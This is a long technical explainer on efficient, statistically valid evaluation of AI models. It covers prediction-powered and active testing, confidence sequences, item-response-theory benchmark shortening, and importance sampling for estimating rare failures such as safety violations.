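A new model starts with the average u of the earlier ones. The evaluator then repeats four steps:

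1. Give every question a selection probability q. Early on, this favours questions that would best improve the prediction of the model's overall accuracy. Later it favours questions with a large √(p(1 − p)), where p is the predicted chance of a correct answer.
2. Mix in some uniform sampling, typically 5%, so that no question's probability falls below a twentieth of the uniform rate.
3. Draw a question, run it, and record z, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
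4. Compute (average prediction over all questions) + (z − p)/(Nq), then update u.

The final estimate is the average of the values from step 4. Each value is right on average for the same reason as in AIPW, so a bad factor model makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

The researchers took results for about 4,400 models from a public leaderboard, used the older half as history and tested the method on the newer half. With complete histories, its effective sample size was four to five times that of uniform sampling. On MMLU-Pro, for example, 1,500 questions gave an interval as narrow as about 7,500 uniformly drawn ones would. The method's effective sample size was 1.8 to 2.4 times that of the best of several competing methods.

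The second comparison is probably the better guide. The uniform baseline, according to its printed formula, selects each question by an independent coin toss and divides the number of correct answers by the planned number of questions instead of the actual number. For a model with 50% accuracy, this estimate has twice the variance of one from an ordinary random sample of fixed size. If the experiments used that formula, part of the fivefold gain comes from a weak baseline.

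The gain also depends on how many past results are available. With only 0.1% of them, the advantage over the competing methods was small, and it disappeared at the two largest budgets. For a benchmark with no past results, the researchers took v from similarly worded questions in another benchmark, and the effective sample size was at most 1.32 times that of uniform sampling. These figures don't include the extra queries on other models needed to tune the method.

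The 95% intervals contained the true accuracy in close to 95% of runs, including for the newest models. At the smallest budgets, coverage fell short of 95% by less than a percentage point. The mathematical guarantee is approximate and improves as the budget grows. According to the paper, a simple guarantee for a budget of exactly 1,200 questions would give an interval of ±157 percentage points, which is useless because accuracy always lies between 0% and 100%.

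The evaluator also has to draw questions with replacement, so the same question can come up twice. When the researchers excluded used questions but kept the old formulas, the intervals missed the true accuracy much too often at moderate and large budgets, because the q in the formula was no longer the real selection probability.

### Adding predictions to active testing

Prediction-Powered Active Testing adds a control variate to LURE, the weighted average that active testing uses. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues start with a predictor that guesses the correct label for every item. Comparing the tested model's output with that guess gives a predicted loss for the whole pool. Before applying LURE's weights, they replace each measured loss with

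measured loss − λ × (predicted loss − average predicted loss)

Suppose the average predicted loss is 0.3 and λ is 1. An item with a measured loss of 0.9 and a predicted loss of 0.8 then has an adjusted loss of 0.4, and an item with 0.1 for both has an adjusted loss of 0.3. The adjustments cancel over the pool, so the average stays the same. But the adjusted losses are closer together, so a small sample estimates their average more precisely. The selection rule also changes to favour items whose adjusted loss is likely to be far from zero, with some uniform sampling mixed in.

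The researchers tried setting λ to ½, setting it to 1, and estimating it from the labels. Estimating it adds a small bias that shrinks as more labels are collected. The next table shows median squared errors, in millionths, after 500 labels. Keggdirected describes networks of chemical reactions in cells, and CIFAR-10 contains photographs in ten classes.

| Method | Keggdirected | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
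| Uniform random sampling | 410 | 1,300 |
| LURE | 14 | 2,500 |
| Active inference | 45 | 98 |
| Prediction-powered, λ = ½ | 11 | 100 |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 1 | 4 | 170 |

On CIFAR-10, LURE did worse than random sampling, probably because its surrogate predicted the losses poorly. Adding predictions with λ = ½ cut the typical error to about a fifth of LURE's. The method's 90% confidence intervals contained the true loss in 89–90% of runs, compared with 68% for LURE.

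Ashouritaklimi and colleagues also tried a simpler method, uniform random sampling with a prediction-powered correction, on four datasets, where it beat LURE without that correction. A team with a good predictor and little time could reasonably start there. None of these experiments tested a language model, so the size of the gain for chatbots or agents is unknown.

### Stopping when the result looks good

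An evaluator who watches the results come in will be tempted to stop as soon as the interval supports the conclusion they want. This is called optional stopping, and it makes an ordinary 95% interval unreliable, because the 5% chance of missing the true rate applies to a single sample size chosen in advance. If the evaluator computes a new interval after every 100 of 1,000 tests, the chance that at least one of the ten misses the true rate is about 19%. With 20 equally spaced checks it is about 25%, and with no limit on the number of checks, a miss is eventually certain. Stopping at a favourable moment makes it more likely that the final interval is one of these misses.

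If the evaluator decides in advance to check the results ten times, they can use a 99.5% interval each time. Each interval then has a 0.5% chance of missing the true value, so the chance that any of the ten misses is at most 5%. Each interval is about 43% wider than a 95% interval would be.

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each test, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true rate. The evaluator can therefore check the results as often as they like and stop at any time, for any reason. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), which tests claims about the internal workings of AI models, gives a simple construction. It allows the interval after test n an error chance of δₙ = 6 × 0.05/(π²n²). These chances add up to 5% over all n, because the sum of 1/n² is π²/6. The interval after test n is then the observed rate plus or minus √(ln(2/δₙ)/(2n)).

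The next table compares the confidence sequence with two intervals for a sample size fixed in advance, all at an observed failure rate of 4%. The middle column uses the same type of formula as the confidence sequence but applies the whole 5% error chance to one sample size.

| Tests | Ordinary interval | Same formula, one look | Confidence sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±3.8 points | ±13.6 points | ±25.9 points |
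| 1,000 | ±1.2 points | ±4.3 points | ±9.5 points |
| 10,000 | ±0.4 points | ±1.4 points | ±3.4 points |

Allowing for unlimited looks at the results makes the interval roughly twice as wide. The rest of the difference comes from assuming the largest possible variance, which is much too cautious when failures are rare.

A method based on betting avoids most of this excess caution. Suppose an evaluator wants to show that a model's failure rate is below 10%. They start with an imaginary stake of 1 and multiply it by 1.06 after each pass and by 0.46 after each failure. If the failure rate were exactly 10%, the average multiplier would be 0.9 × 1.06 + 0.1 × 0.46 = 1, so the game would be fair. The chance that a fair game ever multiplies the stake by 20 is at most 1 in 20, so an evaluator whose stake reaches 20 can reject a failure rate of 10% or more and stop. With five failures, this happens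 after 124 tests, a failure rate of 4%. The simple confidence sequence would need about 2,800 tests at that rate. To get a full confidence sequence, the evaluator plays such a game against every possible failure rate and keeps the rates they can't yet reject.

Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, combine betting with the factor model and AIPW formula from Factorized Active Querying, whose own intervals are valid only for a budget fixed in advance. They find that very small selection probabilities slow the growth of the stake, because the resulting large weights could push it below zero unless the evaluator places much smaller bets. In their simulations with 500 questions, no selection rule was best in all five settings, and uniform sampling with betting was competitive in each.

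Two other papers also combine predictions with confidence sequences. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) builds one sequence for the average of a score that is easy to obtain and another for the score's average error on audited cases, then adds the two. *AV-AIVAT* (2026) evaluates game-playing agents. It corrects each hand's payoff to reduce the variance, stops when the confidence sequence is narrow enough, and reports a 74-fold saving.

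### What each guarantee requires

| Guarantee | Requirements |
|---|---|
| Prediction-powered estimate is unbiased | Uniform random checks, and a predictor and λ chosen without using the checked labels |
| AIPW estimate is unbiased | A known, non-zero checking probability for every item, and a prediction fixed before its check |
| Factorized Active Querying's interval is valid | Known, non-zero probabilities at every draw, drawing with replacement, a large budget fixed in advance, and selection probabilities that settle down |
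| Prediction-Powered Active Testing's interval is valid | Probabilities that never fall below a fixed fraction of the uniform rate, a large budget fixed in advance, few extreme losses, and a variance that settles down |
| Betting confidence sequence is valid | Results within known limits, known, non-zero selection probabilities, and bets and predictions chosen before each result |

Tuning the predictor on the checked answers can easily ruin an estimate. If an engineer rewrites the grader's instructions until its grades match the reviewers' on all 400 checked answers, the measured error is zero and the formula returns the grader's raw failure rate. The engineer needs a separate set of labelled answers for tuning.

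Adaptive selection also needs its own formulas. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most work on prediction-powered AI evaluation assumes that selection ignores earlier results.

Actual selection probabilities can also differ from the planned ones. Suppose reviewers skip the longest 5% of answers in a pool of 10,000 to save time. Those 500 answers then have zero probability of being checked, even if the sampling program recorded a higher one. If they include 100 failures that the grader also missed, the estimated failure rate will be about one percentage point too low, even if reviewers check all the remaining answers.

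## Using earlier models' results to shorten a test

Factorized Active Querying predicts a new model's results from those of earlier models, then corrects the predictions using the new model's answers to randomly drawn questions. Most methods for shortening a benchmark skip this correction, so they can sometimes estimate a score on thousands of questions from a few dozen. However, they rely on the new model passing and failing in much the same pattern as earlier models.

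Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, shorten a benchmark in two steps. The evaluator first uses a table of every earlier model's result on every question to choose a small set of questions. The evaluator then finds a formula that predicts the earlier models' full scores from their results on that set. A new model answers only the chosen questions, and the formula estimates its score on the whole benchmark.

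### Anchor points

Suppose four earlier models have answered ten questions, with these results:

| Questions | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | pass | pass | pass | pass | 0.5 |
| 6–8 | fail | fail | pass | pass | 0.3 |
| 9–10 | fail | fail | fail | pass | 0.2 |

These results suggest that the questions in a row are interchangeable, so a tester can run one from each row and weight the result by the row's share of the benchmark. A new model that passes questions 1 and 6 and fails question 9 gets a predicted score of 0.5 + 0.3 = 80%.

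Anchor Points, a method that Vivek and colleagues published in 2024, groups questions by which earlier models passed them. As Bowyer and colleagues describe it, the method treats each question as a list of results, one per earlier model, and uses k-means to group questions with similar lists. It then runs the most central question in each group and weights the result by the size of the group. Clustering by embedding, described earlier, groups prompts by their content instead.

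The prediction depends on the new model passing or failing the questions in each group together, as earlier models did. If it passes question 1 but fails questions 2 to 5, and otherwise follows the pattern, its true score is 40%, but the method still predicts 80%.

### Item response theory

Psychometricians, who study how to measure people's abilities with tests, have a more compact way to describe a question. Item response theory gives each test-taker an ability and each question a few fixed properties. In the two-parameter version, the chance of a correct answer is

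p = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is its discrimination. The difficulty is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance. The discrimination says how sharply the chance rises around that point. On a question with b = 0 and a = 1.5, models with abilities of −1, 0 and 1 have chances of 18%, 50% and 82%. With a = 0.5, the chances are 38%, 50% and 62%, so the question does much less to separate them.

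A computer program finds the values of a, b and θ that best fit the table of earlier results. The evaluator then keeps a and b fixed and estimates θ for each new model from its answers. How much one answer adds to that estimate is the question's Fisher information:

information = a²p(1 − p)

A question with discrimination a = 1.5 gives 1.5² × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.56 units of information if the model would pass it half the time, but only 0.11 if the model would pass it 95% of the time. The standard error of the ability estimate is roughly 1/√(total information), so an evaluator who wants a standard error of 1/3 needs nine units. That takes 16 questions that the model would pass half the time, or about 84 that it would pass 95% of the time. Because information grows with the square of discrimination, a highly discriminating question can be more informative than one that better matches the model's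 ability. For example, a question with a = 3 that the model would pass 90% of the time gives 0.81 units.

Two well-known methods build on this model. tinyBenchmarks, by Maia Polo and colleagues (2024), clusters questions by their fitted parameters and runs one question from each cluster. It then estimates the new model's ability, uses the predicted chance p as the score for each unasked question, and combines the resulting score with a cluster-weighted average like that of Anchor Points. metabench, by Kipnis and colleagues (2025), divides the range of abilities into bins, picks the most informative question for each bin, and predicts the full score with a flexible regression curve.

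tinyBenchmarks and metabench both need results from many earlier models. *Scales++* (Bean, Seedat and colleagues, 2025) reports that tinyBenchmarks used 319 models and came within about two percentage points of the full score. metabench used more than 5,000 models and kept less than 3% of the questions in a collection of six benchmarks. Few private benchmarks will ever have results from that many models.

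### Choosing questions to suit the model

The most informative question for a weak model is usually too easy for a strong one. Computerised adaptive testing, which some school and university exams use, therefore picks each question according to the answers so far:

1. Start with an average ability, usually 0.
2. Find the unused question with the most information at the current estimate.
3. Run it and record the answer.
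4. Re-estimate the ability from all the answers so far, and return to step 2 until the budget runs out or the standard error is small enough.

Suppose every question has a = 1.5, and the evaluator expects abilities to follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the model passes a question of difficulty 0, its estimated ability rises to 0.49, so the next question should have a difficulty of about 0.5. If the model fails that one, the estimate drops to 0.13.

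When the difficulty of the questions matches each model's ability, weak and strong models both get about half of them right, so the share of correct answers is not a useful score. The ability estimate accounts for which questions each model answered, so it can put weak and strong models on the same scale.

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, applied this procedure to six language models at 61 to 94 training checkpoints each. They fitted the question parameters to results from 102 other models. The table shows two kinds of error. The rank error is the number of places between a model's predicted and actual rank on another benchmark for the same skill. The fluctuation is how much the score varies from one checkpoint to the next.

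| Questions | Rank error: random, share correct | Rank error: random, ability | Rank error: adaptive | Fluctuation: random, share correct | Fluctuation: random, ability | Fluctuation: adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 | 29.0 | 18.2 | 10.7 |
| 50 | 15.2 | 11.1 | 8.8 | 19.1 | 15.7 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 | 19.8 | 17.8 | 6.1 |
| 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 | 10.2 | 10.9 | 4.9 |

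Most of the improvement in ranking comes from scoring by ability, which also works with randomly chosen questions. Choosing questions adaptively mainly makes the scores steadier, which helps an engineer tell whether the last week of training improved the model. By 500 questions, the three methods rank models about equally well.

The length of the test can vary too. Hofmann and colleagues stopped one test when the standard error fell below the average gap between neighbouring models on a leaderboard. On a benchmark of everyday reasoning, the test took about 20 questions early in a model's training and more than 80 midway through.

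In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) applied the same procedure to six safety benchmarks, scoring responses for safety instead of correctness. They fitted the parameters to most of their models' results, then measured how well a short test ranked ten other models. The figures are rank correlations between the short test and the full benchmark, where 1 means an identical order.

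| Benchmark | Items | Items run | Adaptive | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | over 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

The paper reports a saving of 99.9% on AIR-Bench, but this compares six items with all 5,694. A random selection of 38 items reached a rank correlation of 0.93, so the saving over random selection is at most about 30 items. On SafetyBench, random selection reached 0.90 with about 556 items, while adaptive selection had not reached that level when the researchers stopped at around 3,000. Even a short test that puts ten models in the correct order can be wrong about how often each of them fails, because rank correlation only measures order.

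### Eleven methods, on similar and on stronger models

All these comparisons leave open which step makes the methods accurate, and whether that step would still work on a model unlike the earlier ones. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) examined both issues in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*. They ran 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, with results from at least 84 models on each, and allowed every method 50 questions per new model.

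One experiment used a random three quarters of the models as earlier models and the rest as new ones. The other used the lower-performing half as earlier models and the top 30% as new ones. Zhang and colleagues repeated each experiment 100 times. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

| Method | New models similar | New models stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Random questions, plain average | 4.8 | 4.6 |
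| Random questions, regression | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Best of 10,000 random sets, regression | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| Question set and regression optimised together | 3.0 | 8.2 |
| AIPW | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| tinyBenchmarks, blended version | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| tinyBenchmarks, item response only | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| Anchor Points, regression | 3.6 | 13.4 |
| Lasso, a regression that discards most questions | 3.6 | 16.6 |
| Principal components | 3.7 | 14.9 |
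| Anchor Points, weighted average | 4.9 | 5.6 |

Among similar models, a very simple method did almost best. It picks 50 questions at random and fits a ridge regression, which gives each question a weight and penalises large weights. Averaged over the benchmarks, its error was 37% lower than that of the plain average. The best previously published method, the blended version of tinyBenchmarks, cut the error by 30%. Searching 10,000 random sets for the best one increased the simple method's reduction only to 42%, so the prediction formula evidently matters much more than the choice of questions.

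For similar models, Zhang and colleagues' averages don't support their claim that random sampling beats every other method if it gets twice as many questions. Random sampling with 100 questions had an average error of 3.3 points, and three of the other methods had smaller errors with 50. Cutting random sampling's error by 37% would take roughly two and a half times as many questions.

With stronger new models, nearly all of this benefit disappears. The simple regression's error was about three times that of the plain average, and extra questions barely reduced it. With 200 questions, its error was still 11.1 points, while the plain average's had fallen to 2.0. Only AIPW, the bias-corrected estimator from the previous section, still beat random sampling, which it did on 18 of the 19 benchmarks. It was 13% better on average with 50 questions and 2% better with 200.

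A simplified example shows how the same formula can help in one case and fail in the other. Suppose the earlier models' true scores average 40%, with a standard deviation of 5 points. A random set of 50 questions measures a score with a standard error of about 7 points, so most of the differences between models on those questions are noise. The regression therefore moves each prediction about two thirds of the way back towards 40%. For a model like the earlier ones, this lowers the typical error from 7 points to 4. But if a new model has a true score of 70% and gets 70% of the 50 questions right, the formula predicts 50%, because it removes about two thirds of the real improvement as if it were noise.

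Low similarity can cause errors even without a jump in score. Zhang and colleagues measured how often two models pass and fail the same questions, beyond what their scores alone would produce. Two models that each score 80% would agree on 68% of questions by chance. If they agree on 84%, they show half of the possible extra agreement, so their similarity is 0.5. For almost every method except random sampling, the error tended to grow as similarity to the earlier models fell. This was also true of AIPW, because its variance depends on how well the earlier models' results predict the new model's.

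### Better selection, with the same limit

Bowyer and colleagues, who work mainly on similar models, found that careful selection does add something once the prediction step is good. Their selection rule, called minimum redundancy maximum relevance (mRMR), uses mutual information. The first question chosen is the one whose results tell most about the earlier models' full scores. After that, each candidate gets the score

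(information about the full score)/(average information shared with the questions already chosen)

and the highest score wins. For example, a candidate with 0.30 bits about the full score that shares 0.25 bits with the chosen questions scores 1.2. A candidate with only 0.20 bits that shares 0.05 scores 4, because it adds more that is new.

For the prediction, they use kernel ridge regression. A new model's predicted score is

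Σ αᵢ(cᵢ + 1)²

where cᵢ is the number of chosen questions that both the new model and earlier model i answered correctly, and the weights αᵢ come from the earlier models' full scores. The square lets the formula use pairs of questions. Passing two particular questions together may say more about a model than the two passes would separately.

The next table gives root-mean-square errors, in percentage points, with 30 earlier models and a tenth of the questions. These count large misses more heavily than the averages in the previous table. In the second column, the new models came from a developer's family, such as Qwen or Llama, that had no members among the earlier models. In the last two columns, the new models were the top 30%.

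| Method | Similar models | New family | Stronger than the bottom 70% | Stronger than the bottom 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mRMR with kernel ridge | 1.9 | 1.9 | 8.6 | 11.4 |
| tinyBenchmarks | 2.4 | 2.6 | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| Anchor Points | 4.9 | 5.4 | 10.1 | 11.7 |
| Random, plain average | 3.5 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| AIPW | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 3.6 |

The methods worked almost as well on models from an unfamiliar developer, but worse on stronger models. In both tests on stronger models, random sampling beat every method except AIPW, and AIPW's lead was small enough to be chance. mRMR with kernel ridge put 8% of pairs of similar models in the wrong order, but 24% of pairs when the new models were stronger than the bottom half. Random sampling got 12% of those pairs wrong.

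The last column is a harsh test, since it skips the models between the bottom half and the top 30%. A new release is often only a little better than the best earlier model. But even in the second-to-last column, where the gap is much smaller, mRMR's error was more than twice that of random sampling. Bowyer and colleagues advise against using their question sets on models much better or worse than the earlier ones. mRMR favours questions of medium difficulty, and a very strong model may pass them all.

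Adaptive testing can give a strong model harder questions only until it runs out of them. Hofmann and colleagues point out that the fitted statistical model gives roughly the same maximum difficulty to every question that no earlier AI model answered correctly. A new model that is better than all the earlier ones soon reaches those questions, and their difficulty estimates don't show which are harder. Hofmann and colleagues recommend refitting the parameters regularly with results from new models, so some new models still have to take the full test.

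### Attempts to depend less on earlier failures

Bean and colleagues' method, Scales++, chooses questions by the skills and knowledge they require instead of by which models failed them. GPT-4o rates each question from 0 to 5 on 16 scales, such as logical reasoning and knowledge of social science. The evaluator clusters the questions by these ratings and runs one question per cluster. To estimate the score on the full benchmark, the evaluator combines the cluster-weighted average with regressions that predict the new model's success from the ratings. Scales++ requires 16 ratings per question, whereas tinyBenchmarks requires answers from about 300 earlier models, so Scales++ can be used on a benchmark before any model has been tested on it.

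The researchers tested the method on 28,659 questions from six benchmarks. Of the 395 models, they treated the 95 most recently released as new. The figures are average errors in percentage points. The random baseline gave each benchmark its proportional share of the questions.

| Questions run | Random | tinyBenchmarks | Scales++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 72 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| about 143 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
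| about 287 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| about 573 | 1.4 | 2.5 | 1.4 |

With 143 or more questions, tinyBenchmarks did worse than random selection on these newer models, which agrees with the other tests on stronger models. Scales++ clearly beat random selection only with the smallest set. It did better on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, where its error on six recent models was 3.5 points with 1% of the questions, compared with 5.3 for random selection. With 2%, the errors were 2.9 and 3.2. Scales++ relies on a model doing about equally well on questions with similar ratings, and no longer on models sharing old failures. The chosen questions can still miss a failure that depends on something outside the 16 scales, such as the wording of a request.

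Earlier models may also have answered different questions from one another, which rules out most of these methods. Helm, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses*, compare models by the text of their answers to similar questions, and predict a new model's score from the scores of the models it most resembles. On 18 tasks, with one question per task, their method had an average error of 14 points, compared with 29 when the new model's result on that question was used as the estimate. With eight questions per task, simply averaging the new model's results was more accurate than their method, with an error of 9 points against 11, and an ensemble had an error of 7. Their proof assumes that new and earlier models come from the same distribution, so it doesn't cover a model that is stronger than all the others.

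Predicting whole benchmarks from other benchmarks has held up better over time. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) presents BenchPress, a method that summarises each model by two numbers fitted to a public table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks. In a test on 27 models, BenchPress used five of each model's scores and data from before its release to predict the model's other scores, with a median error of 4.8 points. Testing a model on about 50 randomly chosen questions would give a similar median error if the model passes half the benchmark's questions, but BenchPress doesn't require running any questions from the benchmark it predicts.

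*Submodular Benchmark Selection* (Smola, 2026) studies which benchmarks to run for this purpose. It recommends repeatedly adding the benchmark that most improves the correlation between each benchmark in the table and its closest match among those selected. On models released later, this rule was the best or close to it among the selection rules compared. However, these methods predict overall scores, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that running a benchmark can still reveal where a model fails.

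### Failures that no earlier model had

An estimate of a benchmark score can still be accurate when the new model does unexpectedly well or badly on a few questions, because its results on most questions are close to what earlier models' results predict. In a safety test, however, the unexpected results are often what the evaluator is looking for. A developer who has changed the training method or given the model new tools may want to know whether this has introduced a kind of misbehaviour that the last model didn't have.

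Suppose a safety benchmark has 1,000 prompts. Every earlier model responded safely to 900 of them, and the models differed on the other 100. Only those 100 distinguish the earlier models, so a method that selects 50 prompts for a shorter test takes them all from that group. The new model handles all 100 safely but gives a harmful answer to 60 of the 900. The short test finds no failures and predicts a failure rate of about zero, when the true rate is 6%. A uniform random sample of 50 prompts would contain three of the failures on average, and would miss them all only about 4% of the time.

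The formulas give little or no value to a prompt that every earlier model passed. Its mutual information with their full scores is zero, and item response theory predicts that a new model's chance of passing, p, is close to 1, so p(1 − p) is close to zero. Some evaluators remove such prompts outright. Before choosing a fixed set, Spagliardi and colleagues discarded every prompt whose results had a variance of 0.01 or less across models. They had at most 82 models for any benchmark. With 82 models, a single one that differs from the rest produces a variance of 0.012, so the rule removed exactly the prompts on which all the models had the same result.

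Because the two-parameter model requires a to be positive, it also cannot represent a prompt on which otherwise safer models behave worse. This might happen if the safer models are also more capable and find a harmful shortcut that weaker models miss. The fitted value of a for such a prompt ends up near zero, so the model treats the prompt as almost uninformative. This is useful on ordinary benchmarks because it helps filter out questions with wrong answer keys. Hofmann and colleagues found that a random selection of 100 questions from one benchmark contained 0.75 such questions on average, while an adaptive selection contained 0.01. But a failure peculiar to better models can produce the same pattern of results as a wrong answer key, so the method also avoids prompts that would reveal such failures.

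A single ability score can hide a change in a model even when the test includes prompts that the change affects. Spagliardi and colleagues acknowledge that safety may not be one trait, since a model can refuse direct requests for harm and still obey malicious instructions hidden in a document. If a new model gets better at refusing direct requests but worse at resisting hidden instructions, its estimated ability may stay the same. Fitting several separate abilities could help, but only for differences that the earlier models showed.

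To fix these problems, the evaluator has to run some of the prompts that looked uninformative, because adding more prompts chosen in the same way won't help. AIPW with uniform random selection includes such prompts automatically. An evaluator who prefers an adaptive test can set aside part of the budget for a uniform random sample of the whole benchmark and compare the failure rate on that sample with the predicted rate.

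The random sample has to be fairly large to be reassuring. Ruling out a failure rate of 1% takes about 300 clean results, which would use up most of the saving on a benchmark of 400 prompts, such as HarmBench. A shortened test is therefore best suited to frequent comparisons of closely related models, such as checkpoints from one training run, where a fuller test before release can still reveal a missed failure.

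## Estimating how often a rare failure happens

A few hundred tests without a failure can rule out a failure rate of 1%, but a developer with millions of users may need to know whether the rate is one in 10,000 or one in ten million. Random sampling is a poor way to find out, because a precise estimate requires about 100 failures. If the rate is one in 10,000, the standard error after ten thousand tests is as large as the rate itself, and reducing it to a tenth of the rate takes a million tests.

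An error of 100% makes the result nearly useless. If many evaluators each run 10,000 tests on this model, 37% of them will see no failures, 37% will see one, 18% will see two and 8% will see three or more. Those who see none will report a rate of zero, although by the rule of three they have only ruled out rates above about three in 10,000.

### Rare inputs and rare outputs

A failure can be rare because only a few unusual prompts trigger it, or because any prompt can trigger it but seldom does. In the first case, the evaluator has to find one of those unusual prompts, since repeating an ordinary one won't reveal the failure. In the second, the evaluator can use any prompt but needs thousands of answers to see a failure.

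How often a model fails in use depends on both the prompts it receives and the randomness in how it samples tokens, but most research varies only one of these. Some researchers have the model always output its most likely next token and estimate how often a random prompt leads to the failure. Others fix the prompt and estimate how often random sampling leads to the failure.

### Importance sampling

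Importance sampling makes the failure common in the tests and then corrects for having done so. Write p(x) for the probability of an input or output x in the situation the evaluator cares about, and let h(x) be 1 if x is a failure and 0 otherwise. The failure probability is

μ = Σ p(x)h(x) = Σ q(x) × (p(x)/q(x)) × h(x)

where q is any other distribution that gives a positive probability to every possible failure. The second form is an average over q, so the evaluator can draw n samples from q, called the proposal distribution, and compute

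estimate = (1/n) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

The ratio p/q is the importance weight. The Horvitz-Thompson estimator uses the same reasoning for a finite pool.

Suppose an assistant leaks a password in one of 10,000 answers to a certain prompt. Half of the leaks print the password in the text and half hide it in a web link. An engineer makes two modified copies of the assistant that leak far more often:

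| | Original | Balanced copy | Lopsided copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a printed leak | 0.005% | 25% | 50% |
| Chance of a hidden leak | 0.005% | 25% | 0.0005% |
| Weight of a printed leak | | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |
| Weight of a hidden leak | | 0.0002 | 10 |

In 500 answers, the balanced copy leaks about 250 times. Weighting each leak by 0.0002 gives an estimate of 250 × 0.0002/500 = 0.0001, which is the correct rate, with a relative standard error of 4.5%. The original assistant would need to give about five million answers to estimate the rate as precisely.

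The ideal proposal is q(x) = p(x)h(x)/μ, which produces only failures, in the same proportions as the original. As when an evaluator selects items in proportion to their losses, a single sample would then give the exact answer. Nobody can build this proposal, because it requires knowing μ and every possible failure, but it shows what to aim for. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, write the variance of the estimate as

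(μ²/n) × ((1 − r)/r + D/r)

where r is the share of the proposal's samples that are failures. D is the chi-square divergence, which measures how far the mix of failures under the proposal departs from the mix under the original. A good proposal makes r large and keeps D close to zero.

The lopsided copy has the same r as the balanced one, about one half, but a D of about 25,000. In 99.75% of runs, its 500 answers contain about 250 printed leaks and no hidden ones. The estimate is then 250 × 0.0001/500 = 0.00005, half the true rate, with an apparent relative standard error of 4.5%. The 95% interval is about 4.6 to 5.4 leaks per 100,000 answers, but the true rate is 10. In the other one run in 400, a hidden leak appears with a weight of 10 and raises the estimate to about 2%, 200 times the true rate. These rare overestimates balance the usual underestimates, so the method is still unbiased.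 But its real relative standard error is 1,000%, more than twice that of 500 answers from the original assistant.

The evaluator can't detect the problem from a typical run, because all 250 observed weights are equal. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that in their own method, where the weights seen so far help to steer the training of the proposal, those weights cannot show that the proposal covers failures nobody has seen. Drawing a tenth of the answers from the original assistant would cap the weights at 10 and lower the weight of a hidden leak to about 5. That limits the effect of a single hidden leak on the estimate but doesn't make one likely to appear.

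Long outputs make it harder to keep the weights similar. An answer's weight is the product of the ratios for its tokens, so a ratio of 1.05 at each of 100 tokens gives a weight of about 130, and a ratio of 0.95 gives about 0.006.

### Making rare inputs more common

Wu and Hilton (2024) set out this problem for language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They tested models of one, two and four layers, tiny by commercial standards, on eight kinds of random input, such as strings of English words or pieces of Python code. The rare event was a particular token being the model's most likely next token. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs to get reference probabilities, then kept the tokens for which the event's probability was between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They allowed each estimation method 65,536 model calls, so random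 sampling would usually not produce the event even once.

Wu and Hilton's two importance-sampling methods both use gradients, which indicate how much each possible change to the input would raise the model's score for the target token. One method chooses the token at each position separately, making tokens that should raise the score more likely. The other takes a random walk through possible inputs, replacing one token at a time and tending to keep replacements that raise the score, so it can find tokens that work only in combination. The first method did better on the smaller models and the random walk did better on the larger ones. Wu and Hilton attribute this to larger models responding more to combinations of tokens.

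Both methods can count only the failures they find. As an extreme case, Wu and Hilton describe a model that computes a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input that gives a particular hash is practically impossible, but the probability of getting that hash is easy to estimate by treating the hash as random.

Another method needs no example of the failure. It records the model's last internal state for n random inputs, splits each state into two uncorrelated parts, and combines every first part with every second part. From 65,536 inputs, this gives about 4.3 billion artificial states, and the method counts how many would produce the target token. It assumes that the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated parts can still be dependent. The method did better than random sampling but worse than importance sampling.

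How well a method does depends on how the researcher scores its errors. Wu and Hilton used the loss

t/e − ln(t/e) − 1

where t is the true probability and e is the estimate. An estimate ten times too low costs 6.7, an estimate ten times too high costs 1.4, and an estimate of zero costs an infinite amount. Estimates of zero were common, so they first adjusted each method's results with a formula fitted to the known answers. An evaluator with a new model has no known answers to fit.

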